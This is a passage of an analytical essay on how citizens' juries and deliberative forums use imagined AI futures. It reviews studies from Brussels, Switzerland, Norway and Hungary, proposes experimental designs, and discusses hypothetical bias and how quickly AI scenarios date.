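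That month another 503 people in the same two countries took part in a forum on AI agents with Meta, Microsoft and four other companies. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were wary of letting agents handle medical or financial matters, but more open to it if the user had to approve each action before it became final. A conditional answer like this still holds even if forecasts about agents turn out to be wrong.

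The best evidence that deliberation itself can change opinions about AI comes from an experiment by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues in Norway. They ran a deliberative poll on using AI to decide where refugees should settle, help move people from welfare into work, and inform parole decisions. A control group let them separate the effect of taking part from changes that would have happened anyway. Participants became more supportive of AI overall after learning about the three uses, according to a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the deliberative polling lab.

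Participants in several of these exercises became more supportive of AI, while those in 2008 became less supportive of most enhancements. The subjects differ too much for this contrast to show that real technology reassures people and speculation alarms them. Many people who are happy for software to help with parole decisions would still object to a brain implant.

### An assembly without a scenario

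The Swiss assembly held in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, shows what citizens may discuss when nobody gives them an imagined future. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen residents of French-speaking Switzerland. Of these, 734 answered a survey and 177 volunteered for the assembly. The final 40 were chosen by weighted lottery.

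On the first day, an expert explained the history of AI, how it works and what resources it needs. Two members of parliament also talked about regulation and digital sovereignty. Participants heard more experts on the second day, then spent the rest of their time choosing five main issues and writing 20 proposals. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for works made by humans, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

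In the survey, 63 per cent of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 per cent for job losses. Jobs became one of the assembly's five issues and uncontrollable AI did not, though the report's preamble includes a call for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously. Defenders of scenarios could argue that people need a story before they can turn a distant worry into proposals. Critics could reply that the assembly was right to put the problems it understood first. Either reading is possible, because there was no similar group that had read a scenario to compare with the assembly.

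Participants left with a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant change. They had spent four days in an AI research centre, hearing experts, meeting politicians and getting to know each other, and any of these could have contributed.

The British dialogue looked further ahead, considering which skills people would need in 2, 5 and 10 years. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, report on 45 members of the public who spent about 13.5 hours discussing AI in the home, leisure, work, education, travel and healthcare. Most didn't expect to need more skills to use AI within ten years, because they thought the tools would keep getting easier to use. Instead, they wanted to understand AI well enough to control when it was used.

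Many of their answers extended present trends, a habit that futures literacy laboratories try to break. One woman expected AI to be "a progressive thing" that people would learn along with as it advanced, which may prove right. The dialogue did bring out values that don't depend on whether the year is 2028 or 2036. A woman from London thought a robot could serve hospital meals perfectly well but would take away human contact that patients need.

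### Why a change of opinion can't isolate the scenario

Suppose a jury reads a story about AI, deliberates for a month, and becomes 15 points more worried. That change could include

change = *T* + *F* + *S* + *D*

where *T* is everything that would have happened anyway, such as news about AI or the effect of answering the same survey twice. *F* is the effect of the plain facts in the briefing, *S* is what the story adds to them, and *D* is the effect of discussion and experts. A before-and-after survey gives only the total. A very large *S* would look the same as a very large *F*, although critics would call the former distortion and nearly everyone would call the latter learning.

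A control group like Stanford's removes *T*, which is valuable when AI is constantly in the news. But it can't separate *F*, *S* and *D*, because its members attend no part of the event. Chang and colleagues say the control group's purpose is to show that changes after deliberation result from the event, which doesn't require showing which part of the event caused them.

The 2008 forum had no control group, and Cobb describes its design as only quasi-experimental. Participants received the briefing and answered the opening questionnaire before the first meeting. Anyone who read the scenes first had therefore already been somewhat influenced by them when the organisers measured the "before" opinion.

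A third survey, between the reading and the discussion, would help a little. If worry jumped after the reading and fell during the discussion, that would look like correction, but worry might have fallen anyway as the memory of the story faded. The equation is also too simple, because it adds *S* and *D* as if they were independent. The dispute is about whether *D* changes the size of *S*, and answering that requires comparing groups that get the reading, the discussion, both, or neither.

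### A two-by-two trial

Researchers could settle much of this by randomly dividing people into four sets. Two sets would get a vivid briefing and two a plain one with the same facts. For each briefing, one set would discuss it in small groups, while people in the other would study it alone for the same amount of time. Everyone would have the same expert material and would answer privately at the end.

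Take the story about the AI that allocates intensive-care beds, and suppose participants rate their support for banning such systems from 0 to 100. Among people who work alone, the average is 40 with the plain briefing and 52 with the vivid one. The story's pull is therefore 12 points. The question is what happens to that pull among people who talk, and the answer is the interaction term:

interaction = (vivid − plain, with discussion) − (vivid − plain, without discussion)

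The table shows four invented results for the people who discussed the briefing.

| Pattern | Plain briefing | Vivid briefing | Story's pull | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 40 | 43 | 3 | 3 − 12 = −9 |
| Catching up | 49 | 52 | 3 | 3 − 12 = −9 |
| No change in the pull | 48 | 60 | 12 | 12 − 12 = 0 |
| Amplification | 40 | 60 | 20 | 20 − 12 = +8 |

In both of the last two rows, support for a ban among people who read the vivid story is 52 without discussion and 60 with it. A researcher who studied only these people might conclude that discussion amplified the story's effect. That would be true in one row, but in the other, discussion raised support by 8 points whichever briefing people had read, so the increase had nothing to do with the story.

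The correction and catching-up rows have the same interaction but nearly opposite interpretations. In the correction row, discussion brings readers of the story back towards everyone else, as if they had decided it was unrepresentative. In the catching-up row, readers of the story keep their view, and readers of the plain briefing move towards it after talking. The story would then have shown people early what others worked out through discussion, which is what defenders say a good scenario does. Researchers therefore have to report all four averages. They should also watch for overcorrection, in which groups suspicious of the story react against it and end up below the groups that read the plain briefing.

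Existing studies each cover half of this design. The experiment with letters from 2050 compared vivid and plain versions among people reading alone. The Finnish assembly in Satakunta compared groups that had and hadn't imagined 2050 before a discussion, and found little difference. Comparing the two results can't isolate the effect of deliberation, because the studies differed in subjects, countries and questions.

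The trial would have to be fairly large. People who talk together come to resemble each other, so ten members of one group provide less information than ten people answering separately. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a tenth of their variation lies between groups, using groups of ten multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The trial would then need about 350 people in each of the four conditions, or 1,400 altogether, with 70 discussion groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 9 points.

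That is far beyond a citizens' assembly of 40, but Meta's 2023 forum had more than 1,500 people in 166 groups, plus controls. An organiser working at that scale could run the trial by writing a second version of the briefing and asking some participants to work alone. The organiser should assign people to the four conditions only after they arrive, to avoid the uneven turnout of 2023.

The trial should also measure forecasts and values separately, because discussion might correct one and leave the other alone.

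A further set of groups could mix people who had read the vivid story with people who had read the plain briefing. If the story's pull weakened only in the mixed groups, organisers could easily reduce it by no longer giving every juror the same story.

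## Who writes the scenario and who sets the question

The political objection to imagined futures is that whoever supplies the future decides which questions people get to ask, even if the scenario is perfectly balanced. Suppose a story about AI tutors had no effect on jurors' forecasts or values. The organisers would still have chosen the jury's subject by handing it out. Jurors who read the story would discuss how teachers should supervise the tutors and who may see pupils' records. If the organisers had instead asked how schools could help pupils who fall behind, the same people might have recommended smaller classes or free breakfasts and never mentioned AI.

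Whoever writes the scenario and sets the question has what political scientists call agenda-setting power. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few large technology companies hold much of this power in AI, which risks narrowing the range of futures people imagine. A citizens' jury could widen that range again, unless its organisers build the exercise around the future those companies already have in mind.

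Juries usually take up an issue that people are already arguing about. If the technology doesn't exist and nobody has heard of it, the organisers have to assemble a concerned public themselves, and they may end up looking for a problem that suits the technology. Defenders of such juries can cite Collingridge's point that by the time a public has formed, changing a technology is slow and expensive. Somebody therefore has to raise the question early, but that person needn't want the technology built, and participants could be free to change the question.

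The usual remedy is to let participants write the futures themselves. *Public participation in futuring* (Barendregt, Bendor and van Eekelen, 2024) reviewed 85 papers about exercises in which members of the public imagined futures, on all kinds of subjects. It ranked the exercises on Arnstein's ladder, a scale that runs from manipulating people to giving them control. Only 16 gave citizens real power over the process or its results. Another 44 informed people, consulted them or gave them a limited say, and the other 25 were too hard to classify.

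Many of these exercises let people write the visions, but organisers set the goals beforehand and experts analysed the results afterwards. Participants started only three of the 85 exercises. In one, residents of Korneuburg in Austria persuaded their town to draw up a plan for its future, and kept votes on the committee that ran the project. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) found that AI projects, too, mostly ask people for their preferences and give them little say over the design.

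### The Brussels jury on rationing electricity

A citizens' jury in Brussels shows that people can write their own futures and still have no control over the question. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), who helped to organise the jury, describe it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*. Their research project started from the idea that electricity might run short in future, and that an AI system could then decide which households got power during a brownout. The system was purely conceptual, with no data, algorithm or plan for its use.

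The organisers advertised online and in the street, and about 100 people volunteered. The organisers chose 20 of them by weighted lottery. The jury met for three eight-hour sessions at weekends. Although the jurors were paid, only 14 of the 20 came to the first session, 12 to the second and 9 to the third.

The jurors spent about a third of their time learning. They heard evidence from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, and took home a folder of reading. Members of local energy-sharing schemes, who already share electricity with their neighbours, could also have given evidence but did not, because of practical difficulties and the researchers' own assumptions about who counts as an expert.

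In the third session, the jurors wrote utopian or dystopian stories of at most 15 lines about life with the system. They were asked to say when and where the story took place, who was there and what was happening. They illustrated the stories with DALL-E, which generates images from text. Pop Stefanija and Heyman think the exercise helped jurors form opinions about what the system must never do. That is plausible, but there was no comparison group that didn't write stories, and at most nine jurors took part in the exercise.

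The jurors could imagine as grim a future as they liked, but they were less free to question whether AI should be used in it. Early in the planning, the researchers told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all. They thought the question was legitimate but felt they had to keep to the subject of their project, which was AI. The jury's design also drew on "guidance ethics", a method for working out how to bring a technology into society responsibly, which leaves out the question of whether to use it. One juror complained in a questionnaire that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary".

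The question the organisers had ruled out came up anyway in an exercise where jurors had to choose which of two fictional households should get power, knowing very little about either. The discussion became emotional, and jurors appealed to solidarity, fairness and people's vulnerability. Pop Stefanija and Heyman detected an unspoken conclusion that some of these choices might be too complex for an AI system. The jury might have made this its main recommendation if the organisers had allowed that debate.

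Jurors also kept asking how the system would work, what data it would use and how it would reach decisions. These questions went unanswered because nobody had designed the system. The jury produced lists of values and of households to prioritise, along with seven guiding principles.

| Value | What the AI system must do |
|---|---|
| Fairness | Guarantee everyone's primary needs |
| Solidarity | Redistribute in favour of disadvantaged people |
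| Safety | Never cut off power without checking the situation |
| Impartiality | Leave out certain discriminatory data |
| Privacy | Collect and process as little data as it can while still working properly |
| Transparency | Open its algorithms to auditing, in ordinary language |
| Justice | Let users object, and take their objections into account |

Pop Stefanija and Heyman had hoped the jury would improve on the abstract lists of principles that experts write, and found it ironic that the jury's list looked so much like them. The last four principles would suit almost any AI system. The first three have more to do with electricity, and the solidarity principle would rule out simply selling scarce power to whoever pays most. The principles also conflict. To favour disadvantaged households, the system has to identify them, perhaps from records of income or illness, but the privacy and impartiality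 principles limit the use of such records. Jurors could hardly decide which principle should take priority when nobody could say what data the system would need.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman credit the jury with including people whom AI ethics usually ignores, teaching them enough to take part, and treating their experience as knowledge. They also think a jury suits early-stage technologies better than surveys or focus groups do. But they say this jury narrowed the problem, favoured credentialed experts, and risked using public participation to approve a technology without changing it. They conclude that juries can partly correct the abstractness of AI ethics if organisers examine how their own methods limit what people can say.

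This self-assessment is unusually frank, but one jury isn't enough to tell which of its features made the principles so abstract. The missing technical details, the ban on the basic question and the push for consensus could all have contributed. Pop Stefanija and Heyman suggest trying again with a more mature technology. Jurors would then get answers to their questions, but the problem of deliberating too late would return.

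Another option is to invent the details. The organisers could describe one system that ranks homes by medical need, a second that cuts off each street in turn, and a third that lets households trade their share. Jurors would then have something definite to argue about. But every detail the organisers add is a decision they have made for the jury, so a more concrete scenario also gives its writer more power.

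### Exercises that gave participants more freedom

Other recent exercises loosened some of these restrictions. In July and August 2024, a series of citizen dialogues on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, let participants leave AI out of the future they wanted. *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) reports on the dialogues, which involved 30 people in Nigeria, 23 in Japan and 23 in Germany. Sessions lasted three and a half hours in Japan and six hours in the other two countries.

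The organisers chose the three possible subjects (education, public services, and arts and culture), based partly on an earlier survey of policymakers and the public. Each subject came with a question such as "What if personal genAI learning companions were the new standard in education?" In small groups, participants tried out AI tools, mapped the consequences of their "what if", chose an aim for society, and then worked backward from a future in which society had achieved it. The worksheet told them that the aim didn't have to involve the technology.

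All 14 groups kept AI in their desirable future. That could be a sincere endorsement, since participants already had fairly positive attitudes to AI, averaging about 4 out of 5 in each country. But the opening question had asked them to imagine that AI was already established, so a group that wanted a future without it would have had to reject the premise of most of its work that day.

The format doesn't seem to make people approve of everything, though. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags) covers the wider series, which involved 284 people in six countries. Some discussed facial processing technology, with questions such as what would happen if the police adopted it. Afterwards, 75 to 100 per cent of participants, depending on the country, said facial processing could be part of a desirable future, compared with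 96 to 100 per cent for generative AI. The comparison is rough, because people chose which technology to discuss.

The dialogues produced some requests that a company or ministry could use. Nigerian participants wanted cheap tools that work on low-data connections. Japanese participants asked for standard guidelines on AI in education rather than regulations, while German participants leaned towards legally binding rules. The general findings were vaguer, and their headings, such as accessibility, safety and privacy, resemble the Brussels principles. So being free to leave AI out doesn't by itself make people's conclusions more specific.

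Participants in another project could decide what the AI was. Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops on AI agents in 2024 and 2025, described in *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design*. Members of the public, including students, priests, journalists and retirees, took part in the first two workshops, with 8 in the first and 6 in the second. They completed a story that began with someone waking to find that an AI agent had done something extraordinary or awful. They also built models of agents from materials such as Lego, modelling clay and magazine cuttings, and described how each might help or harm a community.

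This produced 14 models, each with its own story, but the researchers then had to work out what a developer could do with them. In the third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and campaign groups placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 and gave initial views on whether they would work. But every workshop had new participants, so the people who had made the models weren't there to explain them. Schneiders and colleagues think it would be better to involve the same people throughout. Otherwise, experts could easily develop a gadget without understanding why somebody wanted it.

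The researchers also admit to influencing the participants. Both public workshops began with a short introduction to AI, and they chose the examples, as people who work in a computer science department. Participants need some idea of what an agent is before they can invent one, so it's hard to see how organisers could avoid this entirely.

Smith and colleagues describe a workshop on openness, or how far developers should let other people inspect, use and change their AI models. Seventy-five people registered, mostly from the United States. More than half worked in universities, and the rest mainly in civil society, industry and government. Groups of seven to nine imagined the world they wanted in ten years' time, then planned actions and listed questions for research. The organisers didn't aim for consensus, because they believed seeking it would suppress conflicts and minority views.

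Participants described similar visions of shared prosperity, human rights, democratic control and a healthy environment, which few people would oppose. Their proposals for action differed. Some would make openness compulsory, but another would have models "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Some would give legal protection to developers who release open models, and others would make developers liable for foreseeable harm.

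This may be the most useful result of any of these exercises, because it shows legislators which choices remain. If the Brussels jury had worked this way, it could have reported that solidarity and privacy conflict and explained how jurors would weigh them. However, Smith and colleagues identified most of the tensions afterwards, by comparing incompatible proposals, so the participants may not have argued about them face to face. The participants were also invited or nominated specialists, and a random sample of the public might disagree about different things.

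In a Berlin workshop in May 2026, participants invented their own plots, but the organisers decided how good or bad each group's future would be. SCRIPTS, a research group that studies liberal societies, organised the workshop with a science fiction bookshop. Its *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026) recounts how 17 people, including a doctoral researcher, a company's head of AI and a retired IT specialist, split into three groups. One had to imagine a dystopia, one a utopia and one something in between. Each group had a coach who knew science fiction well.

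The dystopia began in a robot doctor's waiting room and ended at an Olympic opening ceremony in Berlin, where the crowd watched screens because the city had failed to win the actual Games. In the mixed future, some children learned with a public AI while richer families paid for a better one. The utopian group described a day in the life of Kai, a teenager. AI helped him learn and left his teachers more time for debate, and the town built a skate park in record time because AI had cut the bureaucracy.

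Policymakers could learn little from three short stories, and the stories' moods don't reflect public opinion, since the organisers assigned them. But the utopian group found that it had to change politics before it could imagine AI going well. Its members imagined breaking up monopolies, sharing out technology companies' profits and introducing a basic income. A question about AI products might well have missed these values or policy choices.

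| Exercise | Who took part | What the organisers fixed | What participants made | What others could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brussels jury | 9 to 14 volunteers | AI would ration electricity | Stories, images and principles | Broad limits on such a system |
| Citizen dialogues | 76 people in three countries | Subjects and "what if" questions | Desirable futures and steps towards them | Requests about cost, rules and training |
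| AI agent workshops | 14 members of the public, then 43 specialists | AI agents as the subject | 14 models with stories | First views on feasibility |
| Openness workshop | 75 registered specialists | Openness as the subject | Visions, actions and research questions | A list of unresolved conflicts |
| Berlin workshop | 17 people | The year 2036 and each story's mood | Three short scenarios | Ideas for further discussion |

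### Whether writing the future solves the problem

People who write their own futures may retell ones they have seen. Isabella Hermann, who coached the utopian group in Berlin, writes in *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (2026) that positive visions in her earlier workshops were often clichés about flying cars and household robots, or relied on an unrealistic view of human nature. Bad futures seem easier to imagine, since they offer drama and jokes, and people can invent them by picturing present problems getting worse. A jury free to write anything may therefore write mostly dystopias, even if its members aren't especially pessimistic.

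News can have a similar influence. In the citizen dialogues, all five Nigerian groups chose education. Hohendanner and colleagues suggest this may be because Nigerian reporting about generative AI focuses on education. The organisers had also given every group cards summarising local news, so even the futures that groups wrote themselves started from material somebody else had selected.

Discussion won't average out the influence of films that everyone in a group has seen, or of a briefing they all received. But people can still use a borrowed plot to express a real value. A juror who retells a film about a man in love with his computer may be thinking of her lonely brother. A facilitator can find out by asking why she chose that story and what she would change about it.

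People can also get beyond the clichés if they have enough time and a good coach. Hermann's group had only about an hour to build its scenario, and one man said he had never thought so positively about the future. The experience was clearly valuable to him, but it doesn't show whether the group's scenario was original or how much of it came from the coach.

Another risk is that people may become more attached to the organiser's premise when they write about it themselves. Ashkinaze and colleagues come closest to comparing supplied scenarios with self-written ones. In their satellite experiment, people who wrote about a cyberattack disrupting their own lives afterwards supported satellite security more strongly than people who read an expert scenario from a NATO workshop. However, the researchers had chosen the cyberattack, so the participants who wrote were developing someone else's premise.

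If the same thing happens in a jury, asking people to write about life with AI rationing could make them less likely to question it. The Brussels jurors could at least object indirectly by writing a dystopia. But the satellite participants worked alone, had help from AI, and weren't asked whether they accepted the premise. The effect was also much smaller in the companion experiment on science funding. The evidence gives organisers reason to be cautious about treating self-written stories as a safeguard, but it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

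None of these exercises shows what the public as a whole would imagine. In the citizen dialogues, at least 54 of the 76 participants had a bachelor's degree, and Hohendanner and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was rather educated. In Brussels, the jurors said they came partly because they were already interested in AI or civic life. By the final session each juror made up 11 per cent of the jury, so losing one more could have changed its priorities.

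This weakness comes from how participants were recruited, not from having them write their own futures. A citizens' assembly recruited through thousands of invitation letters could do the same. Some members might find writing harder than talking, but they could use pictures, models or role-play instead. The fall in attendance in Brussels isn't evidence against writing, since the jurors didn't write their stories until the last session.

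Organisers also have a practical reason to supply the story. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025), researchers gave lay participants scenarios generated by a language model and asked who could prevent the harms in them, and how. They avoided stories written by people, which tend to combine several effects of AI, because they wanted to study one effect at a time. Separating the effects makes answers easier to compare, but it can divide a concern that people experience as a whole. A mother may object to an AI tutor because it is expensive, holds too much information about her son and keeps him indoors, yet not mind any one of these alone.

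Organisers could give participants more control over the question while keeping a common scenario. They could let jurors rewrite the question after the first day, choose some of the witnesses, or vote at the end on whether to use AI at all. In Brussels, that vote would have taken a few minutes and answered the juror who complained. The jury could still have spent most of its time on how such a system should work.

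Some limits on the question are reasonable. A school authority that has already bought AI tutors may need advice on using them, and a jury that spends four days on whether the purchase was right won't provide much of it. If the authority limits the question to how the tutors are used, it should report the result as advice on that, not as evidence that the public wants them. Similarly, the Brussels principles describe how a few residents would want AI to ration electricity if it had to. They aren't evidence that those residents would choose AI over a simple rota of power cuts.

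Nobody appears to have compared supplied and self-written scenarios on the same question in deliberating groups. A good experiment would have some groups write a story about a brownout, give each story to another group to read, and give a third set of groups a story written by experts. The writers and their readers would have the same story, so any difference between them would come from having written it. Any difference between the two sets of readers would come from the content of the stories.

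To test the political objection, the researchers could ask half the groups in each set how AI should ration electricity and the other half how the city should ration it. They would then count how many groups recommended using AI, and how many raised problems that the organisers' materials hadn't mentioned. If the wording of the question changed the recommendations much more than who wrote the scenario did, organisers who let people write their own futures but still set the question would be keeping the greater influence over the result.

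## Whether values stated about an imagined future last

Even if a citizens' jury writes its own scenario and chooses its own question, its report may be of little use five years later. Jurors say what they would give up for privacy or safety without having to give it up, and they may return to their old opinions after they go home. AI will also probably develop differently from their scenario, so officials will have to work out which of the jury's conclusions still apply.

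### When the choice costs nothing

Economists know the first of these problems well from surveys about wetlands and forests, because nobody collects the money that people say they would pay. When people name a higher sum than they would really pay, economists call the difference hypothetical bias. To measure it, they ask one group what it would pay for something and offer the same thing to a similar group for cash, then divide the average stated payment by the average actual payment. If the first group says it would pay 30 dollars for a hunting permit and the second pays 20, the ratio is 1.5.

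List and Gallet (2001), in *What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?*, combined 29 experimental studies and found that people overstated their preferences by a factor of about 3 on average. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, argued that such averages misrepresent the typical case. One study in the earlier review had measured the stated value with an open question and the real value with an auction, which may partly explain its very high ratios of stated to real value. Murphy and colleagues included only studies that used the same method for both. Their 83 comparisons had a mean ratio of 2.60 but a median of 1.35, because a few extreme results, including one of 25, pulled up the mean.

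In *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (2020), Atozou, Tamini and colleagues found a similar gap between mean and median in 87 studies. They also looked separately at the comparisons in which researchers had tried to reduce the bias.

| Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, all 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with an attempt to reduce the bias | 1.42 | 1.08 |
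| Atozou and colleagues, without one | 2.52 | 1.58 |

The methods for reducing the bias are simple enough for a citizens' jury. Organisers can warn people beforehand that most of us overstate what we would pay, ask them afterwards how sure they are of their answers, or make clear that those answers may affect the decision. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, found that all three helped, as did asking people to choose between options. The last two rows of the table probably don't show the exact benefit, since the studies that used these methods may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

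The 1.4 ratio of stated to actual payments can't be used to correct what a jury says about AI. Researchers can calculate such a ratio for an electric juicer because they can compare what people say they would pay with what they pay when the juicer is for sale. They can't sell jurors a 2045 in which hospital AI explains its decisions, so they have no actual payment to compare with the stated one.

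The bias also varies from one good to another, and economists have no accepted theory to predict how. Atozou and colleagues list three reviews that found less bias for private goods, such as a juicer, than for public ones, such as a forest. A fourth review found more, and a fifth found no clear difference. The bias seems to grow with the sum involved. Murphy and colleagues' simplest equation predicts that people who say they would pay $7.18 would actually pay $3.89, a ratio of 1.8, and that people who say $26.55 would pay $10.24, a ratio of 2.6. Elsewhere their paper gives a ratio of about 1 for a $10 answer, so the direction is more trustworthy than the figures. The largest stated value in their data was $301, so the data are no guide to what people would give up to keep control of advanced AI.

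With AI, even the direction of the bias is uncertain. A juror might say she would never leave her father with an AI carer, then buy one after six months of interrupted sleep. Another might approve of AI carers in principle but be unable to bring himself to switch one on.

The valuation research suggests that the order of people's priorities may be more reliable than the distances between them. In the two predictions above, the second good is worth 3.7 times as much as the first in stated dollars but only 2.6 times as much in real ones. People may also differ less in what they actually pay than in what they say they would pay. Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014), in an addendum to the 2005 review, found that the spread of actual payments was typically about two-thirds that of stated ones. A jury might therefore rank its concerns correctly while exaggerating how much more one matters than another,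 and look more divided than its members would be in practice. But this evidence comes from comparing different goods in different studies, so it is only a hint of how one person's stated priorities compare with their real ones.

### After the participants go home

In June 2008, 108 people from the Kaposvár district of Hungary spent a weekend discussing unemployment and the European Union in a deliberative poll. Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer (2015), in *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event*, report what 90 of them thought in August 2009. They also interviewed a comparison group of 96 people who had been interested in the event but hadn't come.

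| View | Before | Just after | August 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government has a duty to provide jobs for everyone | 38% | 17% | 43% |
| Everyone in need should receive benefits | 53% | 80% | 59% |
| The government should spend more, even if taxes rise | 28% | 34% | 42% |
| Share of tax that the EU should distribute | 10% | 23% | 19% |

The first two changes were large but had disappeared by the following year. Support for more spending kept growing, but it also grew in the comparison group, so the weekend probably wasn't the cause. Hungary had gone through a financial crisis in the meantime. The change on EU taxes looks like a lasting effect, because the comparison group's figure rose only from 15 to 16 per cent.

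Lengyel and colleagues credit deliberation with a lasting effect on answers to two of the 20 questions. One was about open markets, where participants ended up close to their original position while the comparison group turned against the idea. Deliberation may have kept participants from following a wider shift in opinion, which a survey of participants alone would have missed. But with 20 questions, one or two lasting effects should be expected to appear by chance.

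Participants' knowledge lasted better than most of their opinions. After the weekend event they answered more questions about legal rules and local industry correctly, and they kept much of that gain. They didn't learn significantly more about figures such as the unemployment rate, but the comparison group did over the following year. By the end the two groups knew about the same amount overall, so the event affected what kind of thing participants knew more than how much they knew.

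A much larger American event affected opinions similarly but knowledge differently. In September 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for a long weekend. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed them and a control group of 844 past the 2020 election (*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, 2024). Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals, with one party shifting by 40 percentage points in some cases. Ten months later, participants' policy views had largely reverted, and any remaining effect seemed to vanish in comparison with the control group.

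But participants had become more engaged in politics. They followed the campaign more closely, and more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. The event hadn't covered that, and their scores hadn't risen by the end of the weekend, so they had apparently kept learning on their own. In voting intentions a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and 3.8 in the control group.

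Opinions lasted somewhat better in the Canadian city of Edmonton, where a panel on energy and climate met for six Saturdays in 2012 and wrote a report for the city council. *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls* (Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane, 2018) found that members' views changed in two of five policy areas and that both changes lasted at least six months. The panel's 42 hours together, far more than a weekend allows, may have helped, but the follow-up also came sooner than the one in Hungary.

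A group's average opinion can stay steady while many of its members change their minds, if shifts in opposite directions cancel out. Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011), in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, studied a one-day event on energy in Idaho with 61 participants, and reached 44 of them at least seven months later. Average support for the different energy sources was mostly steady, though support for nuclear power fell. But up to about 30 per cent of individuals had changed their preferences substantially by the end of the day, and a similar share had done so months later.

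Fishkin and colleagues argue that reversion doesn't undermine a public consultation, because the consultation is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a good defence of a jury that advises on a law before parliament next month, but a weaker one for a jury that considers AI in 2045, because officials may consult its report long after the jurors have forgotten their reasons. Lengyel and colleagues also found that opinions about European integration were particularly changeable, and suggest that people hadn't formed firm views on something so distant, abstract and complicated, a description that fits advanced AI at least as well.

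None of these four events was about AI or tested a vivid scenario. If a story's influence fades as quickly as most of the opinions in Hungary did, a misleading story may stop affecting jurors' views within a year. But their recommendations will still reflect it, because they wrote them on the last day.

### When the imagined AI starts to arrive

To find out whether people's values change when a technology arrives, researchers need to have asked about them beforehand. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports on the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which was unusually well timed. In late 2021, the researchers asked 1,232 American adults about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. In June 2022, a Google engineer publicly argued that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and ChatGPT appeared that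 November. In spring 2023, the researchers asked 1,169 people the same questions, and then asked another 1,099 people a different set.

Support for giving legal rights to sentient AI was almost the same in 2023 (38 per cent) as in 2021 (37.2 per cent). But people in 2023 saw more signs of a mind in AI, felt more moral concern for it and felt more threatened by it. One in five believed that some existing systems were already sentient, and the median forecast was that sentient AI would arrive within five years. Sixty-nine per cent supported a ban on sentient AI.

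Anthis and colleagues excluded earlier participants from each new wave of their survey, so it compares different people and can't show whether individuals kept their views on AI rights after first encountering chatbots. Support would have risen by one point if 20 in every 100 Americans had started supporting AI rights and 19 had stopped, or if one had started and none had stopped. Samples of this size could also miss a real change of three or four points.

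The words may also have changed meaning. People who read "sentient AI" in 2021 may have pictured a robot from a film, and those who read it in 2023 a chatbot they had used. Most people would not consider ChatGPT sentient, so the 2023 answers are still mainly about something imagined. A better test would be to survey the same people before and after a technology spreads, and ask them each time what they had in mind.

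### How fast AI scenarios date

AI scenarios can become outdated within eighteen months. *The future of AI*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in July 2025, contains five scenarios. In "Plateau", companies run short of good training data, models in 2026 still make basic reasoning errors, and funding for ever-larger systems dries up. By December 2026, real AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some details of "Plateau" were more accurate, such as coding agents becoming routine in software teams.

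A jury that received only "Plateau" in the autumn of 2025 would have prepared for a much slower future than the one that followed. One miss in five scenarios is forgivable, especially since CFG chose them partly to provoke thought and included much faster ones.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published three months before CFG's, erred in the opposite direction, at least at first. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI takes over all coding and then develops into superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it contains many checkable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). The table gives some of their results.

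| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | By June | By October |
| Leading company's head start over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo conclude that measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. Weighting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent, but they prefer to average by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

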